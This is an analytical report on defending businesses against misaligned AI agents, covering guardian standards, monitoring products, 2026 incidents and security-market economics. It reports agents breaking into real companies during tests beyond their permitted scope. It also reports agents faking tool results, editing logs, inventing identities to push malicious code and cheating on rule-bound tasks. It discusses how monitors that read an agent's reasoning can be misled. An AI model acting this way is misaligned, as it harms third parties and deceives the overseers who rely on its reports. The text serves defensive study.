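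The Agent Control Standard also has an optional field for a session's purpose, which must not change. In principle, this lets a guardian judge actions against the original task even if the agent has begun pursuing something else.

Montenegro points out that even if the standard works perfectly, there is often no record of whether anyone authorised a particular action, because a person authorises a goal and the agent then works out which actions to take. The company told the invoice agent to leave nothing overdue, but never decided whether the agent could use an account number from an old email. A guardian deciding whether to allow that payment would have to guess what the company wanted, unless someone had already written a rule.

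When Montenegro wrote in June, the standard's sample implementation was still only planned, and major frameworks for building agents hadn't added support for it. Microsoft released a separate Agent Control Specification six days after the standard's launch. It has the same initials but different decisions, so a buyer whose vendor supports "ACS" should ask which one.

### How independent the guardian is

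The standard describes the guardian as "separate" from the agent it watches. The mandatory requirements for this separation cover how the two programs exchange messages, but not which model, if any, the guardian runs on. A company could apparently meet them with a guardian that used the same model as the invoice agent and a different prompt.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to such monitors because they often share the weaknesses of the agent they watch. Arcjet's *AI agent security* warns that adding a second language model creates "a second prompt-injection target". If a model treats a forbidden shortcut as acceptable, a second copy used as its monitor will probably accept the shortcut too, even without colluding.

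Vendors and analysts also use "independent" in a commercial sense. An unsigned web page, *Guardian Agent*, summarises the research firm Gartner's case for an independent guardian layer: cloud providers' controls usually cover only their own clouds, so a company with agents on several clouds needs its own layer across all of them. That is a good reason to buy a guardian from someone other than the cloud provider. But a guardian that is independent in this sense could still run on a model from the same developer as the agents it monitors.

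A guardian's independence also depends on what it sees. According to the standard's introductory page, users can trace any action to "the reasoning behind it", and OWASP's observability standard includes the agent's written thoughts in its logs. These thoughts help reviewers understand an openly misaligned agent, but a scheming agent would write a misleading account of its reasoning.

The required hook on tool results is more promising. The guardian would receive the account-checking service's reply before the agent could misreport it. A simple rule could then refuse any payment after a failed check, whether or not the agent planned to write a false log entry afterwards.

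Arcjet recommends applying such fixed rules first and only then consulting a second model. It also notes that many products sold as supervisors only read logs, so they detect a refund after the agent has issued it. Arcjet has its own product to promote, but the distinction between supervising an agent and reading its logs is useful for a buyer to raise.

The table grades the two monitoring products with the most detailed documents, and the draft standard.

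| Product or standard | Outside attack | Backdoored model | Open misalignment | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike AIDR and Falcon Guardian | Defended | Not named | Named at most, as threats "originating from AI systems" | Not named |
| Zenity AIDR | Defended | Named at most, as "model manipulation" | Defended, through Intent Breaking | Not named |
| Agent Control Standard, version 0.1.0 | Defended | Not named | Not named, though its hooks would apply | Not named |

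### Tests that attack and tests that observe

Some tests involve attacking the model. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out any of 44 harmful behaviours, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. These results help a company judge how easily an outsider could manipulate its agent, but they don't show what the models would do if nobody attacked them.

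To find out whether a model will break rules without being told to, testers give it an ordinary task with rules and watch what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this with tests of hacking skill for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in July 2026. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or took an action that the rules explicitly prohibited. The testers didn't prompt any model to cheat.

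An automated monitor read the record of each model's reasoning and actions and flagged any cheating. The institute refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found by hand. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These cases are fairly good evidence of open misalignment, since there was no attacker and the models had noticed the rules they broke, which makes it unlikely that they had just misunderstood them.

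### Cheating and concealment

This kind of cheating isn't in itself evidence of scheming. If testers can see a model break a rule, the model hasn't concealed the violation and may not have tried to. A model that hid its cheating well would score low, as would one that never cheated.

Models' later accounts of their actions could be more revealing. The Next Web reports that, when the institute asked models whether they had cheated, they described their behavior as wrong less than half the time. These answers may not be dishonest, because a model can describe exactly what it did and still maintain that it was allowed. To find concealment, testers would need to check whether the model's account of events was false.

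A low rate might also reflect the model's ability to recognise tests, a problem that OpenAI and Apollo Research encountered with o3. A low rate would be an encouraging sign about open rule-breaking, but only weak evidence of how the model would behave if it believed nobody was watching.

A company that buys a finished agent should still ask which model it runs on, how that model behaved in such tests, and whether the vendor can change the model without notice. The Agent Control Standard has an optional inventory of components that would show a change of model and let a guardian refuse a session that uses a model the company has banned.

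### Alignment researchers as assessors

Apollo Research studies scheming and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, so both are closer to alignment research than most security vendors are. Both now assess models for OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with them, METR and the research organisation Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

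Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). The company gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

The developer is the client for these assessments, whether or not it pays a fee. The agreements aren't evidence that an ordinary business could buy the same scrutiny. It might not be able to, because embedded assessors can work with unreleased models and internal records, while the company with the invoice agent may not even see its model's full reasoning.

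Apollo Research at least names the relevant threats clearly. Its work with OpenAI measured covert actions, and its memorandum on insider risk is explicitly about misaligned models. A business could read the published assessments before choosing a model, but it would still have to test its own agent, because an assessor at OpenAI won't have tested the model with the business's tools and its instruction to leave no invoice overdue.

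Embedded assessors may also help close a gap in detecting loss of control that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has criticised. Developers moved quickly to restrict agents after some broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the models can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. The monitoring products give this argument some support, since their detectors are much more specific about attacks than about misaligned agents.

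METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that monitoring has so far failed less because it couldn't detect misbehavior than because people didn't use it. In 25 of the incidents METR collected, an agent both overreached and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, which is much closer to scheming than openly breaking a rule during a test. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

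This is encouraging for a company willing to check its agents' records, but METR could list only incidents that somebody had found. The list would probably not include an agent that hid its actions from both its user and the monitors. Assessors with access to a developer's internal records are better placed than outsiders to find any such cases.

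## The 2026 incidents and how security vendors responded

Some of the best-documented cases of agents overreaching come from cybersecurity tests. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during such tests. To learn how much damage a model could do if someone misused it, developers typically ask it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

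The developers did not blame any of these events on an outside attacker or a planted backdoor. The remaining explanations for each event are that the model made a mistake, was openly misaligned, or was scheming.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

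OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents found a way to use an internal server as a message board, and then a way onto the internet. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

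According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four customer accounts on other online services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents' written reasoning supports this. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Others called it unethical and refused to take part. If some agents could tell that the attack was out of bounds, it's hard to explain the whole episode as a misunderstanding.

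It is less clear whether the agents were also scheming. They found a way to cheat on the test within hours, then tried to make the cheating look legitimate because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained faked tool results, although the ones the investigators saw were obvious trial runs. Agents also edited some logs, but the investigators did not see them alter the original records.

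Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Their main target was the scorer, which is software. But people also read scores and logs, so OpenAI's staff would have had a false record if the tampering had worked, whether or not the agents had the staff in mind. It seems fairest to call the incident open misalignment, with some behaviour close to scheming.

OpenAI's early response also shows what can happen when a security team treats a misaligned model like an ordinary intruder. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the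 next day the agents had found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet. An intruder might have gone elsewhere, but these agents still had the same unsolved tasks.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic described three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth on 9 September. In all four, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

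| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | The company, whose user data the model downloaded and whose records it deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems that installed it, including one at a security vendor whose database the model then entered |
| Internal research model | Looked for other targets when it couldn't reach the intended one | One company, until the model recognised that the target was real and stopped |
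| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Third parties that Anthropic did not name |

In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and said it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

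The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the system was real.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model said more often that it might be real, but continued about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. An agent that had made a mistake should have become more cautious as the evidence improved, so these results favour open misalignment.

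The incidents don't demonstrate scheming. A scheming model would have had something to hide from investigators, but Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions or evade oversight, and had no goals beyond the exercise. Investigators could read Claude's reasoning, which was often wrong, and see what it was doing.

However, when Anthropic paused the replayed incident and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when Anthropic said that operators would not read the answer. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model was less candid with people who might stop it. That would help a scheming model, but it isn't evidence of a hidden plan.

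### Meta and Google

The cases at Meta and Google involved a similar misconfiguration to Anthropic's and the same testing company, Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a Meta model exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. The story cites a report by The Information that the model altered that organisation's internal systems. Irregular said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape.

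On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the companies suffered no damage, that Gemini stopped once it determined the systems were real, and that the incident was not misalignment.

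Google may be right, because a fictional company's name in Irregular's tests overlapped with a real web address. But stopping once is weak evidence that a model was only mistaken. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped by itself, yet it continued the attack in most runs when Anthropic replayed the incident from earlier points. Without similar tests of Gemini, we can't tell whether the Google case was a mistake or open misalignment. The same is true of Meta's case, which has even less public evidence.

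### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found more deception than Anthropic did, and in one of the same models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

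In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone.

The agent aimed its deception at outsiders, not at the institute's staff, who could read its transcripts, so its behavior is better described as open misalignment that included deceiving third parties than as scheming. The distinction matters less to a business than it might seem, because an agent that can invent colleagues to get code approved could presumably do the same to get an invoice approved.

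Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to its own four cases. The company said in September that it would assess the institute's transcripts separately.

AISI also could not establish when the agents knew that their actions were real. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made them believe that they couldn't solve the exercise within its rules, but other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

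### How the security trade interpreted the incidents

Several security companies treated the incidents as a reason to control agents better. Alspach (2026) interviewed executives for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, an article in CRN, a trade publication for companies that sell and install technology. Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv said rogue behaviour was "a repeatable risk pattern" rather than a one-off flaw. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security said businesses can't necessarily expect AI developers to police themselves in the way every organisation wants.

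"Rogue" in this article clearly includes agents that nobody has attacked. The Five Eyes agencies used the word in May only for compromised agents, so the incidents seem to have broadened how at least some of the industry talks about agents.

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's July disclosure, saw a more familiar problem and called the Hugging Face breach more of a "containment story" than an attacker story. McKerchar argued that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome, and that this was also true in Anthropic's cases.

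McKerchar's advice is largely right about prevention. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. The advice also treats the model as something to contain, which a defence against misalignment requires. But McKerchar wrote before Anthropic changed its assessment. A security team that decided in July the only fault was an open connection would close it and have no reason to examine the model.

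Some analysts were more sceptical. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research argues that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's break-ins would have happened without prompting, and asks in the headline whether the disclosures reflected real worry or marketing. The developers did tell their models to break into something, so the first point is fair. But they didn't tell the models to break into these organisations, and Mythos 5 continued despite strong signs that it was doing so.

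Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive, because a story about a powerful model can help the company that sells it. That motive fits less well with Anthropic's September report, which made its models look worse than the July report had. It also doesn't explain the findings of the UK institute, which has no model to sell.

### Which advice deals with which cause

The executives in Alspach's article mostly recommended measures that companies could adopt without knowing why an agent might misbehave. The incidents give some idea of how much each would help.

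| Recommendation | Cause it mainly addresses | Evidence from the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and what they can reach | All four, as groundwork | An accurate list would have shown that Anthropic's test agents could reach the internet |
| Separate identity for each agent | Outside attacks with stolen credentials | OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials |
| Logs of what agents do | Open misalignment | Anthropic had a record of its January case but didn't find it until August |
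| Narrow permissions | All four | OpenAI's agents broke through the limits on their internet access |
| Checks that actions match the agent's purpose | Open misalignment and hijacking | Monitors would have caught most of the cases, but not all |

Inventory and identity mainly help to find the agent responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic knew they were running these agents, so a list of names would have added little. Lowery's version of an inventory is more useful because it includes the data each agent can reach and the actions it can take.

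Rocky Giglio, the founder of Cloud Security Pros, recommended checking that agents keep logs and that someone captures them. The incidents suggest that someone should also read the logs promptly. In OpenAI's case, an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The recommendation that most directly addresses a misaligned model came from Pez Nikpour of the consultancy Slalom, who advised companies to understand an agent's intended purpose and check whether its actions match it. Companies can do this without finding an attacker, but they need records that the agent didn't write.

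Telling an agent its purpose does not reliably keep it within scope. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A business that states an agent's limits only once, at the start of a long task, may get less protection than it expects.

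### What changed after July

The organisations that ran the tests added safeguards. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test and will no longer grant internet access by default.

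Changes to security products and threat lists are harder to link to the incidents. CrowdStrike announced Falcon Guardian in September, after advising OpenAI on its investigation, but it had probably started work on the product before July.

Lakera's manual allows a more direct comparison, because Lakera replaced its off-task detector with the Dangerous Deviation detector between June and November. The new detector might flag the deletion of a company's records, as in the Opus 4.7 case. But it accepts the operator's instructions as a justification, and Anthropic had told the model to attack a company with the same name. The fake identities in the UK institute's tests don't clearly fit any of the detector's three types of danger.

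The clearest example of a threat model being widened comes from research. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* seems to have dropped its exclusion of misaligned models after the summer's incidents. The US agencies' October practices, which define a control incident, also came after the disclosures.

Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so a vendor could run its filter or monitor on it and report when the product would first have raised an alert. This would be better evidence than a score on prompt injection.

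Anthropic has already done this with its own defences. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A guardian agent that reads another agent's explanations could fail in the same way, even if the other agent did not intend to mislead it.

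These results count as tests against open misalignment. The security vendors had not reported such tests of their products. The results probably overstate how well the defences would handle a new kind of incident, since the developers already knew what had happened. OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from its investigation to improve the monitor it tested.

### Whether ordinary businesses face the same risk

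Experts told Alspach that the test conditions differed greatly from those in most businesses, partly because the testers had deliberately reduced some safeguards. Few companies ask an agent to break into a network, and even fewer ask it to solve a problem that may have no solution. The test in the OpenAI incident included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

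The missing safeguards also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise the systems around it. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its cases unlikely in ordinary use, and the UK institute has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

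One of OpenAI's earlier cases weakens this argument. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to compromise an internal server to get them, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attempt failed, but the task was ordinary office work and nobody had told the agent to hack anything. An invoice agent is in a similar position when an account check fails and it still has to meet a deadline.

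The reply to the experts is that most businesses have fewer controls than the laboratories. Fred Rica of the consultancy BDO USA told Alspach that controls are "still lagging" and that many businesses have no central way to control their agents. Lowery said many have no reliable inventory of their agents. Companies may also be slow to notice a problem. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

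Both sides have a point, because test conditions affect how likely an agent is to misbehave, while a company's controls affect how much harm follows and how soon anyone notices. As an invented example, suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 100 tasks under test conditions, and ordinary safeguards reduce this to one in 10,000. An invoice agent that makes 200 payments a week would still make about one bad payment a year, so a business could reasonably want controls on payments even if the experts are right about the tests.

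### How often it happens in practice

The incidents show that uncompromised models can harm real organisations with no attacker involved, but case reports can't establish how often this happens in customers' deployments.

The UK institute's figures are the closest to a rate of unsanctioned actions. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) included such actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The runs were also part of a hacking exercise with open internet access and reduced safeguards, so a company can't use the 21% figure to predict what its invoice agent will do.

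Anthropic's search, by contrast, covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents at that level of severity. Most of those transcripts presumably came from agents that could not reach an outside system, so dividing four by 481 million would greatly understate the risk for agents that can.

Surveys of businesses cover a broader range of incidents. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites SailPoint research in which 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems. SailPoint sells identity software, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also includes unauthorised access from any cause, and many of the agents may have had badly set permissions. The incident in ITPro's headline, in which an engineer followed an agent's advice and exposed user data, sounds more like an unreliable agent than a misaligned one.

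The lack of confirmed cases from ordinary businesses is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept full transcripts and went back to read them, which a company without good logs can't do. Monitoring vendors already collect records from many customers' agents. With their customers' permission, they could have people review a random sample of these records and publish how many harmful actions had no attacker behind them.

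## How market incentives shape which threats are defended

The summer's incidents gave security vendors good evidence that a model can do harm without an attacker, but their products still dealt mostly with attackers. Commercial incentives may partly explain this. Economists studied the market for security long before companies used AI agents, and some of their arguments suggest that vendors would neglect misaligned models even if they took the threat seriously.

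### Products whose quality buyers can't see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates this with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

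In Akerlof's model, the market can disappear. Cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. No cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

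Anderson thought bad security products tend to drive out good ones partly because buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose two vendors sell monitors for invoice agents, and only one has spent heavily on catching misaligned agents as well as hijacked ones. If customers can't tell which monitor is better, they will pay about the same for both, and the vendor that spent more may never recover its costs.

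Buyers can see some kinds of quality, though. During a sales meeting, a vendor can hide an instruction in a PDF and show its filter blocking it. The vendor can't show the absence of scheming this way, because when a monitor raises no alert, the agent may be honest or the monitor may be useless. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford on a similar problem. Someone proposes to build a box with a light that responds whenever a unicorn is in the room, and Spafford asks how they would show that it works.

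A vendor can more easily show that its product detects open misalignment than that it detects scheming, because it can run the product on a record of an agent's harmful action. Buyers' difficulty in judging a detector's quality therefore better explains the lack of detectors for scheming than the lack of detectors for open misalignment. Lakera's and Zenity's detectors fit this pattern, since they cover some harmful actions but not concealment.

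A successful demonstration also does not establish that a product will stop real attacks. In Grigg's example, the owner of a burglar alarm can easily check that it beeps but not that it prevents burglaries, because real burglars look for gaps. Likewise, a filter that blocks the PDF in a vendor's demonstration may miss an attacker who has studied the filter, and may still help sell the product.

### Sellers may not know either

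Grigg's main reply to Anderson is that sellers of security lack information too. A used-car dealer knows which cars are bad, but a security vendor often can't tell how much its product reduces a customer's losses. Grigg therefore rejects the comparison with used cars and describes security as a market in "silver bullets", where buyers and sellers herd towards a common set of "best practices" more to avoid the costs of being different than to improve security.

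Vendors probably don't know which monitors work against scheming, since a vendor with no confirmed cases among its customers has little to learn from. If they did know, guarantees might help, because only a vendor with a good monitor could afford to offer one. Without that knowledge, vendors will probably add protection against misalignment when a standard or a list such as OWASP's clearly calls for it, whether or not the protection works well.

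Surveys show that buyers are poor judges of their own security, but they don't show whether sellers are better judges. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) describes Forrester research commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies gave their controls the same rating for effectiveness, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post's author favours the silver-bullets theory but concedes that this result doesn't distinguish it from Anderson's.

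*The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes an RSA-sponsored survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders, conducted in September and October 2026. Of the respondents who were extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an agent-related incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests that companies may have invested after an incident and become more confident, or that their confidence may exceed their control. The confident companies may also have looked harder and found more incidents. RSA sells identity software, so it benefits if companies worry about agents they can't find, although the respondents didn't know who had paid for the survey.

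### Losses that fall on other people

Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that falls on others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to stop an attacker using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. The US Council of Economic Advisers similarly warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that, because of such spillovers, companies may rationally spend less on security than would be best for society.

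A model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb shows how large the effect could be. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, sets it out. Let v be the chance of a costly incident if a company spends nothing more on security, and L the loss it would bear. If spending z dollars reduces the chance to S(z, v), the company's expected net benefit is:

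[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL, and it may be much lower.

A hypothetical agent has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss. In one case, the company that runs it bears only $1 million of the loss and outsiders bear the rest. In the other, the company bears all of it. For the last two rows, we also assume that the first $10,000 of spending halves the risk, with S = v / (1 + z/10,000).

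| Hypothetical figures | Company bears $1 million | Company bears $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected loss | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Most it would spend under the 1/e rule | About $7,400 | About $73,600 |
| Best spending under the added assumption | About $4,100 | About $34,700 |
| Remaining chance of an incident | About 1.4% | About 0.45% |

With that formula, the best spending is 10,000 × (√(vL/10,000) − 1). It falls to zero if the company bears $500,000 or less of the damage, even though the agent could do $10 million of damage. A company that bears $1 million spends about $30,600 less on security than one that bears all of it, but the expected loss across everyone affected is about $97,000 higher.

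The 37% figure does not hold under all assumptions. Kjell Hausken found exceptions by changing some of the model's assumptions. Willemson then showed that optimal spending can approach 50% of the expected loss within Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, or 100% without a technical condition on how smoothly the risk falls. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians have since extended the original bound to a large range of other functions. The trade site Active Cyber (2026) still describes it as a widely used benchmark.

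The point about outsiders holds even in the exceptions. The company that bears $1 million has an expected loss of $20,000, so even at nearly 100% of that loss, it would spend less than $20,000.

### Whether this favours defences against attack

The fact that some of the damage falls on outsiders doesn't by itself explain why products concentrate on attackers. A company that bears only a tenth of the damage will underspend on defences against both hijacked and misaligned agents. It will favour defences against attackers for this reason only if misaligned agents do a larger share of their damage to outsiders than hijacked agents do.

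The harm an agent causes can fall on outsiders or on its own operator. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. But *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS in April, and the agent's operator bore the loss. The company running the invoice agent would also lose the $40,000, at least at first. Companies that bear such losses have a financial reason to restrain their own agents.

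The victims of other people's agents also buy security products. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were outside attackers. Demand for protection against outside attacks therefore includes some demand for protection against other companies' misaligned models, even if buyers don't ask why those models misbehaved.

Market incentives can also affect how incidents are diagnosed. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), an opinion piece in CyberScoop, for example, Vuksan argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain, and that this had little to do with how capable the models were. Better checks on downloaded packages could have protected the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package, but they wouldn't have changed the model's willingness to publish it.

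Changing who pays for losses can improve security without new technology. Anderson compares how countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the US, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. US banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

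*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a paper on the Bank of Canada's website, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, companies underinvest in security because clients can't observe the companies' spending, even though companies can try to signal it. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of investment or by shifting the cost of attacks from clients to companies. The model is about attacks, but the same logic would apply if a misaligned agent lost a client's money.

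### Vendors' ties to model developers

Security vendors also work with the companies whose models they would have to distrust. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, Palo Alto Networks connects its filters to Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, and Irregular worked on tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta. These vendors might hesitate to advertise a product that treats a partner's model as a possible schemer. They may also need the developer's cooperation to see what an agent is doing.

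But these ties show only an opportunity for influence, and there are commercial reasons to expect the opposite. An independent vendor gains from some distrust of the model, because customers who believed that developers had solved alignment would have less reason to buy outside controls. At least one security firm, GuidePoint Security, openly expressed doubts about developers after the incidents.

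Acquisitions among security companies may matter more. Check Point now sells Lakera's filter, and Okta owns Auth0. Agent products owned by large security companies will probably share customers, sales staff and threat lists with products built to stop intruders. That would favour defences against attacks even if no model developer influenced the product.

### Who is responsible for alignment

A vendor could reasonably argue that alignment is the developer's job, because the developer trains the model and can inspect its weights, which a vendor usually can't. One version of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* took this view when it left scheming to AI safety research. If vendors leave misalignment to developers and developers expect customers to limit what agents can do, the company with the invoice agent may get little help from either.

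Contracts determine how much of a loss falls on the party at fault. Security vendors have long limited what they promise. Grigg describes documents that make large claims for a product, followed by disclaimers of any assurance that it suits the customer's purpose. If the developer's and the vendor's contracts both limit their liability for an agent's actions, the company will bear most of the $40,000 loss.

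That should make the company more willing to pay for protection, since it bears a larger loss (L in Gordon and Loeb's model). Responsibility for alignment therefore explains why a vendor might prefer not to defend against misalignment, but not why its customers would accept that. One likely reason is that many customers don't know which losses they would have to pay for. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that companies are still grappling with who is liable when an AI system's own actions cause a loss.

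### Insurance when there is no attacker

Insurers could improve these incentives by charging more to companies with poorly controlled agents, but insurers first have to decide whether their policies cover a misaligned agent.

Most cyber insurance policies are written around a specific security event, such as an employee's unauthorised access to data. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them on its own, moves through the network and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent's access may have been authorised at the outset. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla AI, called cases with no conventional attacker "the harder cases".

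Hinton (2026) reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM have named four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. The two firms don't specify which policy would pay for each. The invoice agent's misaligned payment doesn't clearly fit any of the four, because there was no fraudster or breach and the company lost its own money. The version with a thief comes much closer to deepfake payment fraud.

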